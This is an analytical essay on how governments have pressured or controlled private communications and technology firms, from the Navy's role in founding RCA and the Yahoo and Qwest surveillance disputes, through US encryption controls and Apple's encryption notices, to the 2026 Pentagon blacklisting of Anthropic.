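The US Navy ran American radio during the First World War, taking over more than fifty commercial stations and closing the rest. It wanted to keep control afterwards, and the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, publicly supported a November 1918 bill that would have made that control permanent. Congress shelved the bill early in 1919, partly because members were angry that the Navy had been buying up radio companies.

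General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, a machine that produced steady radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean. The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it and offered just over $3 million for 24 transmitters, then another $1 million towards the cost of development. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reports that a Navy radio officer, Stanford Hooper, asked General Electric to hold off. Franklin D. Roosevelt, the acting navy secretary, then wrote to ask the company to confer with the Navy before reaching any final agreement. On 7 and 8 April 1919, Hooper and Rear Admiral Bullard met the company's executives in New York and argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. The directors broke off the talks with Marconi.

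The Navy had issued no order. In a 1922 article for Radio Broadcast, Hooper wrote that Owen Young, who led the talks for General Electric, came to think the sale would be unpatriotic. That may be true, but Hooper was hardly a neutral witness, and General Electric had commercial reasons to keep the government happy. It had also spent more than $1 million developing the alternator, which no longer had a buyer. The Navy men suggested that General Electric set up an American radio company to use the machine, and helped draft a charter under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly. Daniels hesitated over the monopoly, and General Electric went ahead without him, founding the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October.

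American Marconi, the largest radio company in the country, lost the most. It had a British parent, and around the start of the war its general manager, Edward Nally, asked Hooper why other companies got government orders and his did not. Hooper recorded that he answered there were "a lot of things about your company we do not like", and that it should get rid of British control. By 1919 the Navy held the company's long-distance stations and did not want to return them to a British-controlled owner. The company could not get the alternator either. Nally concluded that General Electric would have to buy out the British. The parent company sold its shares in September, partly because it believed Congress might otherwise ban foreign control of radio stations.

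RCA took over the stations, the patents and the staff. Its articles of incorporation allowed only US citizens to be directors or officers and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock. Bullard sat in on board meetings for the government. The Navy had failed to get radio for itself, but without owning any shares it had decided who could not buy the key machine (level 2) and had helped to push a foreign owner out of the market.

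Much of this happened in private. The public could follow the Navy's bills and Daniels's speeches, but not Hooper's warning to Nally or the April meetings. The Navy did lose in Congress, but the public could learn from this only that one route to control was closed. Officials who fail to get ownership may still want most of what it would have given them.

### Yahoo and the secret court

Compelled service is a narrower form of control, in which the government orders a company to do something for it that the company is able to do, but leaves its owners and managers in place. It usually belongs at level 1 on the scale of control, because the company can no longer refuse a particular use of its system. In 2026, the US government threatened to compel service from Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

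The Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007, allowed officials to direct communications companies to help them spy on people believed to be outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo received its directives on 8 November and refused the same day. In a letter attached to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (Olsen, 2008), a Justice Department official's sworn statement, Yahoo's lawyer objected that the programme could collect Americans' messages and that the judicial review was too limited and came too late. The lawyer also warned that the law's protection against lawsuits might expire before the directives did, and noted that customers were already suing other companies over similar surveillance.

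The government went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret. On 25 April 2008 the court ruled that the directives were lawful and ordered Yahoo to comply at once. Yahoo's lawyer first saw a redacted copy of the ruling four days later, and was told not to take notes on a page about the kinds of help Yahoo had to give. On 5 May he received a copy to keep, along with a demand for an answer by that evening. The government allowed him one more day. Yahoo then said it would not comply until the court decided whether to suspend the order during an appeal.

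The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008) asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo still did not comply within 24 hours. The first week would have cost $1.75 million, so the total after n weeks would have been

$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1).

The fine would have reached $26 million after four weeks, which a company of Yahoo's size could have paid. After twelve weeks it would have been $7.2 billion, equal to Yahoo's revenue for 2008, according to a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald. On 9 May, the court refused to suspend the order. Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*, and lost its appeal in August.

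In the government's defence, the Justice Department later said that it sought penalties only after Yahoo had argued its case, lost and then disobeyed a court. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in a statement released with the case files (ODNI, 2014), stressed that two courts had found the surveillance reasonable, partly because of rules on whom the agencies could target and how long they could keep Americans' data. Unlike American Marconi, Yahoo got a hearing, but it could not tell anyone about the case.

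The appeal court published a version of its ruling in January 2009 with Yahoo's name blacked out. The name stayed secret until June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked details of the surveillance programmes. The government's request for the fine was marked secret until 2033. The case helped to settle the matter for much of the industry while Yahoo's involvement was still secret. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over* reports that officials had shown documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply.

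The only sign anyone could have seen in time was the law that allowed secret orders. Once a government can issue such orders to a type of company, the lack of a public dispute is very weak evidence that no dispute exists.

### Qwest and the lost contracts

According to Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, the National Security Agency (NSA) punished Qwest for refusing a request, though it had issued no order. He said that the agency asked for Qwest's help at a meeting on 27 February 2001, that he refused because he thought the request was illegal, and that the agency then denied Qwest valuable contracts. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* describes the request as one for customers' calling records. CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* reports that in July 2001 the agency named other companies to receive the work.

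Nacchio had a strong motive to tell this story. He was on trial for insider trading, accused of selling Qwest shares while knowing that the company's prospects were worse than investors thought. His defence was that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the difference. *Qwest* (2007), in Harper's, noted that in 2006 he had spoken of refusing a request in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. A refusal then could not have caused Qwest to lose a contract awarded in July. The February meeting, which would make the story possible, first came up in court papers unsealed in October 2007. There may have been two requests, but the change makes his account less credible.

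*Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) reports that a government filing unsealed later that month contradicted the claim of retaliation. *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (emptywheel, 2007), a blogger's review of the papers, found no apparent dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's lawyers considered illegal. It was unclear whether Qwest lost the contract because it refused.

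A jury convicted Nacchio on 19 counts in April 2007, and he received a six-year prison sentence. An appeal panel ordered a new trial because the judge had excluded an expert witness, but the full court restored the conviction 5 to 4, according to Compass Lexecon's *United States v. Nacchio* (2009). The conviction damages his credibility but does not settle what the NSA did. The jury never heard the claim of retaliation. The appeal panel held that the secret contracts would not have cleared him even if everything he said about them was true. The panel reasoned, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008), that an insider who holds important information he cannot disclose must not trade at all.

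Even an honest witness would have had trouble proving this kind of retaliation, because companies often lose bids. Suppose Qwest had a 30 per cent chance of winning in a fair contest and no chance if the agency wanted to punish it. Losing would then be certain with retaliation and 70 per cent likely without it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so the loss would be only weak evidence of retaliation. The evidence would be much stronger if the agency had cancelled a contract it had already awarded, or if several unrelated agencies had dropped the company in the same month.

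### The four questions applied

| Question | Telephones, 1918 | RCA, 1919 | Yahoo, 2008 | Qwest, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have legal force? | Yes, a law and a proclamation | No, a request | Yes, a court order | No known order |
| Does it reach beyond the dispute? | Yes, to rates and mergers | Yes, to the ownership of another company | No | Yes, if Nacchio was right |
| Does it cost the government something? | Yes, money and popularity | Very little | Very little, in secret | Unknown |
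| Can the company refuse or leave? | No | General Electric could; American Marconi had little choice | Only until the court ruled | It did refuse |

Only the telephone takeover was a binding measure that went beyond the original dispute and that the company could not avoid. It was also the only one the government reversed within a year. RCA kept its limits on foreign ownership, and Congress replaced the law used against Yahoo with another that allowed much the same surveillance under closer court supervision. A government has much less reason to give up control that is easy to maintain and that few people can see.

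## How governments fought private makers of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies learned a great deal by reading other governments' messages, and strong encryption could end that, so from the 1970s to the 1990s the US government tried to stop private researchers and companies from spreading it. The government lost most of the fights that became public. These disputes are the closest precedent for a state trying to hold back an AI model, because encryption also consists of knowledge and software that people can copy.

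### The secrecy orders of 1978

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers at Stanford University, published a method called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys and publishes one while keeping the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key can unlock it, so strangers can exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. According to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes, the NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had never seen the agency's secrets.

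The agency had good reasons to worry. Foreign governments might switch to codes it could not break, or learn from published research how weak their existing codes were. Research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Wallerstein (1982) noted in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some American equipment still dated from just after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

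The first public sign of conflict came in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that a coming conference at Cornell University could break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer thought the talks were legal, but advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, since a prosecution would be harder on a student. The conference went ahead and nobody was charged. The NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

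On 21 April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order forbidding him to tell anyone but federal agents about a cipher device he was trying to patent. The Patent Office issued the order at the NSA's request, as the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires when a defence agency asks for one. Davida risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disobeyed. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal, and it required him to report who had already received his work. At about the same time, the inventors of a cheap voice scrambler also received an order. Time reported that they had already turned down research contracts and consultancies from the NSA.

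Publicity ended both orders. Davida's chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, and newspapers across the country covered the story. The Patent Office withdrew the order against Davida on 15 June, after 55 days. It lifted the other in October, after one of the scrambler's inventors accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman later complained to Congress that the order had helped advertise the scrambler.

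Inman's staff had disagreed about the order. According to a passage from the NSA's history that a reader posted under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's researchers and the staff who protected American codes opposed the order because the scrambler used well-known techniques. The operations branch wanted it, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". An order can therefore come from one faction in an agency and be weak evidence of a settled plan.

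The two cases exaggerate how often resistance to secrecy orders succeeds, because inventors who obey quietly leave no dispute to study. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations found that between 4,100 and 5,100 orders had been in force at any time over the previous twenty years. No court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. Inventors had filed 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the armed services had requested, but many orders covered work by government contractors, who had little reason to object.

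### Papers sent to the NSA before publication

Inman wanted a law that would restrict research on codes much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear research. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade and universities, and his bill failed. The legal threat behind Meyer's letter was also weak. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers told the president's science adviser that using the arms export rules to censor private scientists was unconstitutional. Their opinion became public only in 1980, when a House subcommittee put it on the record.

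At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a group to look for a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would suggest changes or delays, with as much explanation as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the whole process. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

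Accounts conflict on how well the review system worked. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) repeated a judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system, and added that the NSA had responded by threatening to enforce restrictive laws. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is too many to call the system ignored, though many researchers did stay out. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that the system lasted about a decade, then "fell apart" because cryptography had so many uses. Davida had feared that compulsory review would follow, but it did not.

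The NSA had more success with research money and technical standards. It reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, and in 1980 it offered to pay for work by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA system that now protects much of the internet. Adleman feared that his results would be classified and insisted on a civilian grant. He got one, but on the condition that the government could take up to 60 days to review results that might need classification.

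The NSA also intervened in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely. It asked IBM, the designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the NSA had tampered with the standard, but declassified documents later contradicted him. Researchers had suspected tampering and campaigned for a longer key, but they had no order to challenge in court.

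### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. The NSA feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and hurriedly designed an encryption chip with a way in for the government. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government persuaded AT&T to use the chip and promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model. ACM (1994), an association of computer scientists, reports that the White House called the scheme "voluntary" when it announced the chip, named Clipper, on 16 April 1993. But companies could freely export only encryption with the government's way in, and could not expect a licence to export strong encryption without it.

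Before two Clipper chips could exchange messages, each had to receive a 128-bit access field from the other. The field contained the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit scrambled copy of the key for that conversation, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine. Police with a wiretap order would intercept the field, read the serial number and take it to two government agencies. Each agency held half the information needed to unscramble the key, so neither could decode the conversation alone.

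Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a later chip with the same feature, which the NSA had given him. He found that the receiving chip checked only the checksum and did not verify the serial number or the scrambled key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a computer trying made-up fields would need roughly that many attempts to find one that the chip accepted. The two users would then have the NSA's strong encryption, and the police would recover only nonsense.

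Blaze sent his paper to the NSA, and somebody passed a copy to the New York Times. Some AT&T executives could not see why an employee should publish flaws in the company's product, but the managers of Bell Laboratories supported him. In a response to the paper, the government's standards agency, NIST (1994), said the chip still met its basic aim and called it the only technology that gave users very secure communications and still allowed lawful wiretaps.

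The flaw Blaze found was probably less decisive than Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) suggest in *Doomed to Repeat History*, where they describe it as the final blow to Clipper. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip, and anyone with something to hide could buy another kind of encryption. Officials also kept promoting other schemes for storing keys until about 1997, so the flaw did not end the policy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was the industry's warning that stored keys would hold back its growth abroad.

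### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the export rules

American law let anyone make and use strong encryption at home, but it regulated encryption exports like weapons exports. *It Came From Planet Clipper* argues that the export rules probably slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States too. Many companies sold a weaker version abroad or stayed out of foreign markets.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and in 1993 the US government opened a criminal investigation into whether he had exported munitions without a licence. Subpoenas made the case public. His supporters raised money for his defence, and MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book. The export rules did not cover books, so a reader in Europe could scan the pages and rebuild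 the program. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996, after almost three years, without charging him or explaining why. The investigation did not stop the program from spreading.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had invented, and it told him that he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and an appeal court upheld the ruling by 2 to 1 in May 1999. Later that year the court withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the panel did so. The suit ended in 2003 without a final appeal ruling on the export rules, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.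 In a separate case in 1996, another judge sided with the government, which had let an engineer named Philip Karn export a book of source code but not a disk with the same code.

The US government loosened its encryption export rules in steps. In 1996 President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, the agency that would restrict two Anthropic models thirty years later. At first, companies could export encryption with longer keys only if they agreed to keep copies of the keys for the government, but Kehl and colleagues report that pressure from industry and campaigners ended this condition. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all limits on retail products. The new rules, issued in January 2000, kept a one-time technical review and the bans on sales to countries under US embargo.

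### Why the government gave way

Foreign supply and commercial demand together probably mattered most in loosening the export rules. Banks and online shops needed encryption, and foreign companies could sell it to them, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. By the mid-1990s, experts expected losses in the billions of dollars. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* links the 1996 order to the companies' complaints about lost sales. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that even the NSA eventually supported looser rules.

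The courts had a smaller effect. The White House announced its largest change to the export rules four months after Bernstein's appeal victory, and may have wanted to avoid another defeat. But the loosening had begun three years earlier, and Karn's loss shows that the companies could not count on judges. The flaw Blaze found damaged one design but did not change the export rules.

The NSA had also been too pessimistic in the short run. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had expected, so the agency lost less intelligence. He said that if he could choose again, he would want to know how soon researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies as well as governments.

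Frontier AI lacks some of these protections. Zimmermann could write his program alone, whereas a leading model needs a large company and data centres that a government can cut off. But once model weights are on the internet, the government has the same problem it had with Zimmermann's program. Controls on the companies that can build the next model are more likely to last than controls on a model that outsiders already have.

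### Crypto AG and control without conflict

While the NSA was arguing with professors, the CIA secretly co-owned Crypto AG, a leading Swiss maker of encryption equipment that sold to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence had bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. They rigged many of the machines so that their codebreakers could read the messages, and most employees did not know. The Germans sold their share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed the full story in February 2020.

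This was level 4 on the scale of control, state ownership. The founder had cooperated with American intelligence for years and was willing to sell, so nobody had a reason to complain. Some hints surfaced in the 1990s. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, and newspapers reported that the machines were rigged. The company denied it, and many governments kept buying them.

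| Measure | What the public knew | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Order on Davida's device, 1978 | Reported within weeks | 55 days |
| Order on the voice scrambler, 1978 | Reported within months | Under 6 months |
| Investigation of Zimmermann, 1993 | Widely reported | Almost 3 years |
| Weakened Data Encryption Standard, 1977 | Suspected, officially denied | About 20 years |
| Ownership of Crypto AG, 1970 | Rumoured, officially denied | 48 years |

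Secrecy only partly explains why the last two measures lasted so long. IBM agreed to the shorter key and Crypto AG's founder took the money, while Davida and Zimmermann had strong reasons to fight. As in Yahoo's case, a company's silence is weak evidence that it is free of government control. If, for example, 80 per cent of companies under hidden control show no sign of it, and 95 per cent of free companies show none, then silence is 0.84 times as likely from a controlled company as from a free one. An observer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion should lower it only to about 8.6 per cent.

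Secret ownership of a large American AI developer is much less likely than the Crypto AG precedent alone suggests. Crypto AG was a small private company whose owners hid behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. A developer with public shareholders and thousands of employees could not easily hide its owner. It could more easily hide a classified order, or an understanding between officials and a few executives about what a model will do.

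### Apple, the FBI and the British notices

Apple has fought two governments over encryption since 2016, beginning with the United States. In February 2016 the FBI got a court order under a 1789 law, requiring the company to write software that would help unlock the iPhone of a man in San Bernardino, California, after he and his wife had killed 14 people there. Apple's chief executive refused in a public letter. The company argued in court that the law did not give judges this power and that forcing it to write code would violate its freedom of speech. The day before the hearing, the government said it might have another way to unlock the phone. A week later it had done so with outside help, and it withdrew its request. The judge never ruled on Apple's objections, so the case set no precedent for either side.

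In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to hand over its customers' data in readable form. The order was a technical capability notice, which the government can give to companies under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It was aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the keys to a customer's online backups only on the customer's own devices, so that Apple cannot read the backups. That February Apple withdrew the feature from British users and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. In practice the notice put Britain at level 2, since the government was deciding what Apple could offer there.

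The US government took Apple's side. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, and two senior British officials told the newspaper that the US was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. The tribunal set out this history in a judgment of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Apple's first claim had ended after a "change of circumstances", and the company brought a second in July 2026. Two members of Congress wrote, in a letter cited in the judgment, that Britain let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but barred it from discussing the details with Congress.

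The November judgment confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Ministers had argued that even admitting this would harm national security. The judges answered that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a full hearing will follow in the first half of 2027. The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, that the same should apply online, and that elected governments and judges should decide such matters rather than company boardrooms.

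Apple could not discuss the notice in public, but users could see that the feature was gone. A product change in only one country, with no commercial reason, is a better sign of a secret order than anything a company or government says. An AI developer could change a model in the same way.

### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as those companies in a joint statement. They said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had told the government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their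 methods. They also said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

This is close to what the NSA had feared in 1982. Wallerstein wrote that its greatest concern about voluntary review was a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might slip through and badly damage national security. In 2026 the breakthrough went to the government before anyone published it, apparently without an order. In both periods the state relied on cooperation, but there were large differences:

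| | Voluntary review, 1981 | Joint statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the findings | Dozens of academic researchers | Two companies |
| When the government saw them | When the author submitted a paper | Before any publication |
| Who could hear an objection | A panel of five | No announced body |
| What the public could read | Usually the whole paper | That weaknesses exist |

Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers and the NSA understood their work. Consulting two companies is even easier. The old system broke down when many more people took up cryptography, and the new arrangement could fail the same way, since the companies themselves point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Withholding the methods gives people time to replace the weak systems, but others may find the same weaknesses. Both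 companies plan to finish their own move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check how serious the problem is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that a second notice, issued by the NSA alone on 2 December, called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies coordinated their later statements to calm fears. Their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence about the danger.

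On the public evidence, the episode belongs at level 0. Security researchers commonly warn those at risk before publishing a flaw, and the companies had their own reasons to be careful, since their systems depend on the same cryptography. Anthropic had also published results openly when it saw less danger. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) detailed two attacks that did not affect any system in use. It is unclear from the joint statement whether either company wanted to disclose more in December and gave way to officials. If the government can stop a company from publishing findings it wants to publish, the arrangement has moved to level 2, even if both sides still call it consultation.

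## Judging procurement threats and blacklisting

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic left an unusually full public record because the company sued in two courts and the government had to give its reasons in both. The department bargained for months like any large customer, then in February 2026 tried to stop other companies from doing any business with Anthropic.

### From security clearance to blacklist

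American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic, recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to supply all three branches of government.

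Military customers had fewer restrictions than commercial ones. For example, they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Their contracts always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it relied on these customers to comply.

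In the autumn of 2025 the defence department wanted Claude for a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum requiring every departmental contract for AI services to allow any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, an under secretary, and offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

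Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, everyone affiliated with the department and all other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He did not suggest at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

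Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies that relied on them had up to six months to do so. He attacked the company's staff and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

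Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its platform for federal workers, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury and several other departments followed within a week.

The formal findings came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March, and the company received letters the next day. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive one of the underlying determinations until 19 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeal court's account, dates that order to 6 March.

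### What an any-lawful-use term changes

A contract term that permits any lawful use matters for uses that the government's own lawyers consider legal but the developer considers unsafe or wrong. It makes no difference to uses that are already illegal.

Amodei thought both of Anthropic's limits covered uses of this kind. He told Michael that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible in surveillance. For instance, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could do the same for millions and combine the results. On weapons, he objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. The department's policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it.

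Hegseth's memorandum covered all AI contracts, so rival developers faced the same demand. OpenAI accepted it and announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI apparently kept some kind of "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. Amodei was an angry competitor, and the court records do not show what the layer does. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. That suggests other developers were willing to sign, though Hegseth was negotiating and had reason to exaggerate his alternatives.

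Although OpenAI signed, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Three legal tools

Hegseth used two supply-chain laws and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which allows the government to exclude it from contracts. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, identified only one earlier public use of either law, in September 2025.

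Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that foreign parts and software would give attackers a way into military systems. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The department's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

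A 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is broader. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product to disrupt it or deny its function. The law requires similar written findings. The agency must also warn the supplier and hear its reply before acting, unless an urgent threat to national security justifies acting at once.

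| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Defence secretary | Head of an agency | President, or an official acting for him |
| What they must find | An adversary may subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function | The order serves national defence |
| What follows | Exclusion from work on those systems | Exclusion from the agency's contracts and subcontracts | The company must accept the order and fill it first |
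| Where the company can sue | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit | A district court |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets officials place priority orders that a company must fill ahead of its other work. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The Act protects the company from claims by customers whose orders it delays as a result. The president can also allocate scarce goods across the economy, but only after making stricter findings.

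The rules under the Act let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that the terms-of-sale exception covers matters like price and payment, and that a supplier cannot use it to decide what the military does with a product. No court had to settle the question, because Hegseth did not carry out this threat.

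An order to supply the military's existing version of Claude without the two limits would have put the government at level 1 by force. An order to retrain Claude to decline fewer tasks would have been level 3. The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is much less clear that officials can use it to make a company design a different product.

### Essential and dangerous at once

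Hegseth's threats rested on opposite claims. Using the Defense Production Act would have required him to treat Claude as essential to national defence, while designating Anthropic a supply chain risk required him to call its products a danger to it. If officials really feared that the company would secretly sabotage Claude, forcing it to supply more of Claude would have increased the danger.

Judge Lin thought the threats could not both be sincere, and the government's later behaviour strengthened her view. On the morning of 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering first for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency, which is part of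 the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model.

The government can partly reconcile the two claims, because a department may badly need a product and still distrust its maker, and the more it depends on the product, the more harm an unreliable maker can do. Compulsion would have removed Anthropic's right to refuse, so it makes sense as a response to fear that the company would openly withhold its help, but not to fear of hidden tampering, which compulsion might even provoke. The threats of compulsion and blacklisting are easier to understand as pressure, because Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid both.

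### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress assigned challenges under the two supply-chain laws to different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

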